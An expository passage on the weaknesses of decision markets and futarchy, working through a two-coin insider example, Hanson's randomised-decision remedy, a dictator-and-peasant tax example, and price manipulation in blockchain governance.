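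The difficulty remains even if the board must follow the prices. Suppose two coins each pay a dollar on heads. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and coin B is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The coin with the higher price is tossed, and all bets on the other are refunded. Half the time, insiders examine coin B and trade at the last minute, so B is tossed if it has two heads and A is tossed if B has two tails. The other half of the time, there are no insiders.

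An ordinary trader who buys a share in B gets a refund whenever insiders find two tails. The market tosses B three quarters of the time, and B is tossed and lands heads half the time overall, so the share is worth ½ ÷ ¾, or about 67 cents. When no insider comes, the market tosses B at that price, although A is more likely to land heads. The market earns 65 cents on average, but would earn 70 if it tossed A on those occasions. Following the prices is still better than always tossing A, which earns 60 cents. How serious this flaw is depends on how often people have information that the current price doesn't yet reflect.

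Hanson's solution is to condition prices on random decisions. If the market sometimes picks a coin at random and a contract pays out only on those occasions, a share in B is worth 50 cents, because a random choice reveals nothing about the coin. But someone has to make the random decisions and accept the results, and a contract that rarely settles gives people little reason to trade unless the stakes are large.

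Random decisions also can't show how people would react to a policy they expected. Fudenberg and Levine describe a dictator who takes 1 of a peasant's 4 units of corn in peacetime and all 4 in wartime. War comes half the time, after planting. The peasant expects to keep 1.5 on average, more than the 1 he would get by eating the seed, so he plants. In the records, the high tax brings in 4 and the low tax 1, and prices in a market on revenue in randomly chosen years of high tax would match. But if the dictator announces a high tax every year, the peasant eats the seed and the dictator gets nothing. Demski's causal agent has the same weakness, because it judges an action by what happens in trials that nobody foresaw. The dictator discovers the mistake by making it, unlike the government that never tries low redistribution.

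People can also manipulate the prices. Some blockchain projects decide whether to adopt a proposal by comparing the market price of their token if the proposal passes with the price if it fails. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to push the first price above the second without making the token more valuable. The remedies it considers rely on reviewers to judge proposals, so the decision can't be left entirely to the market.
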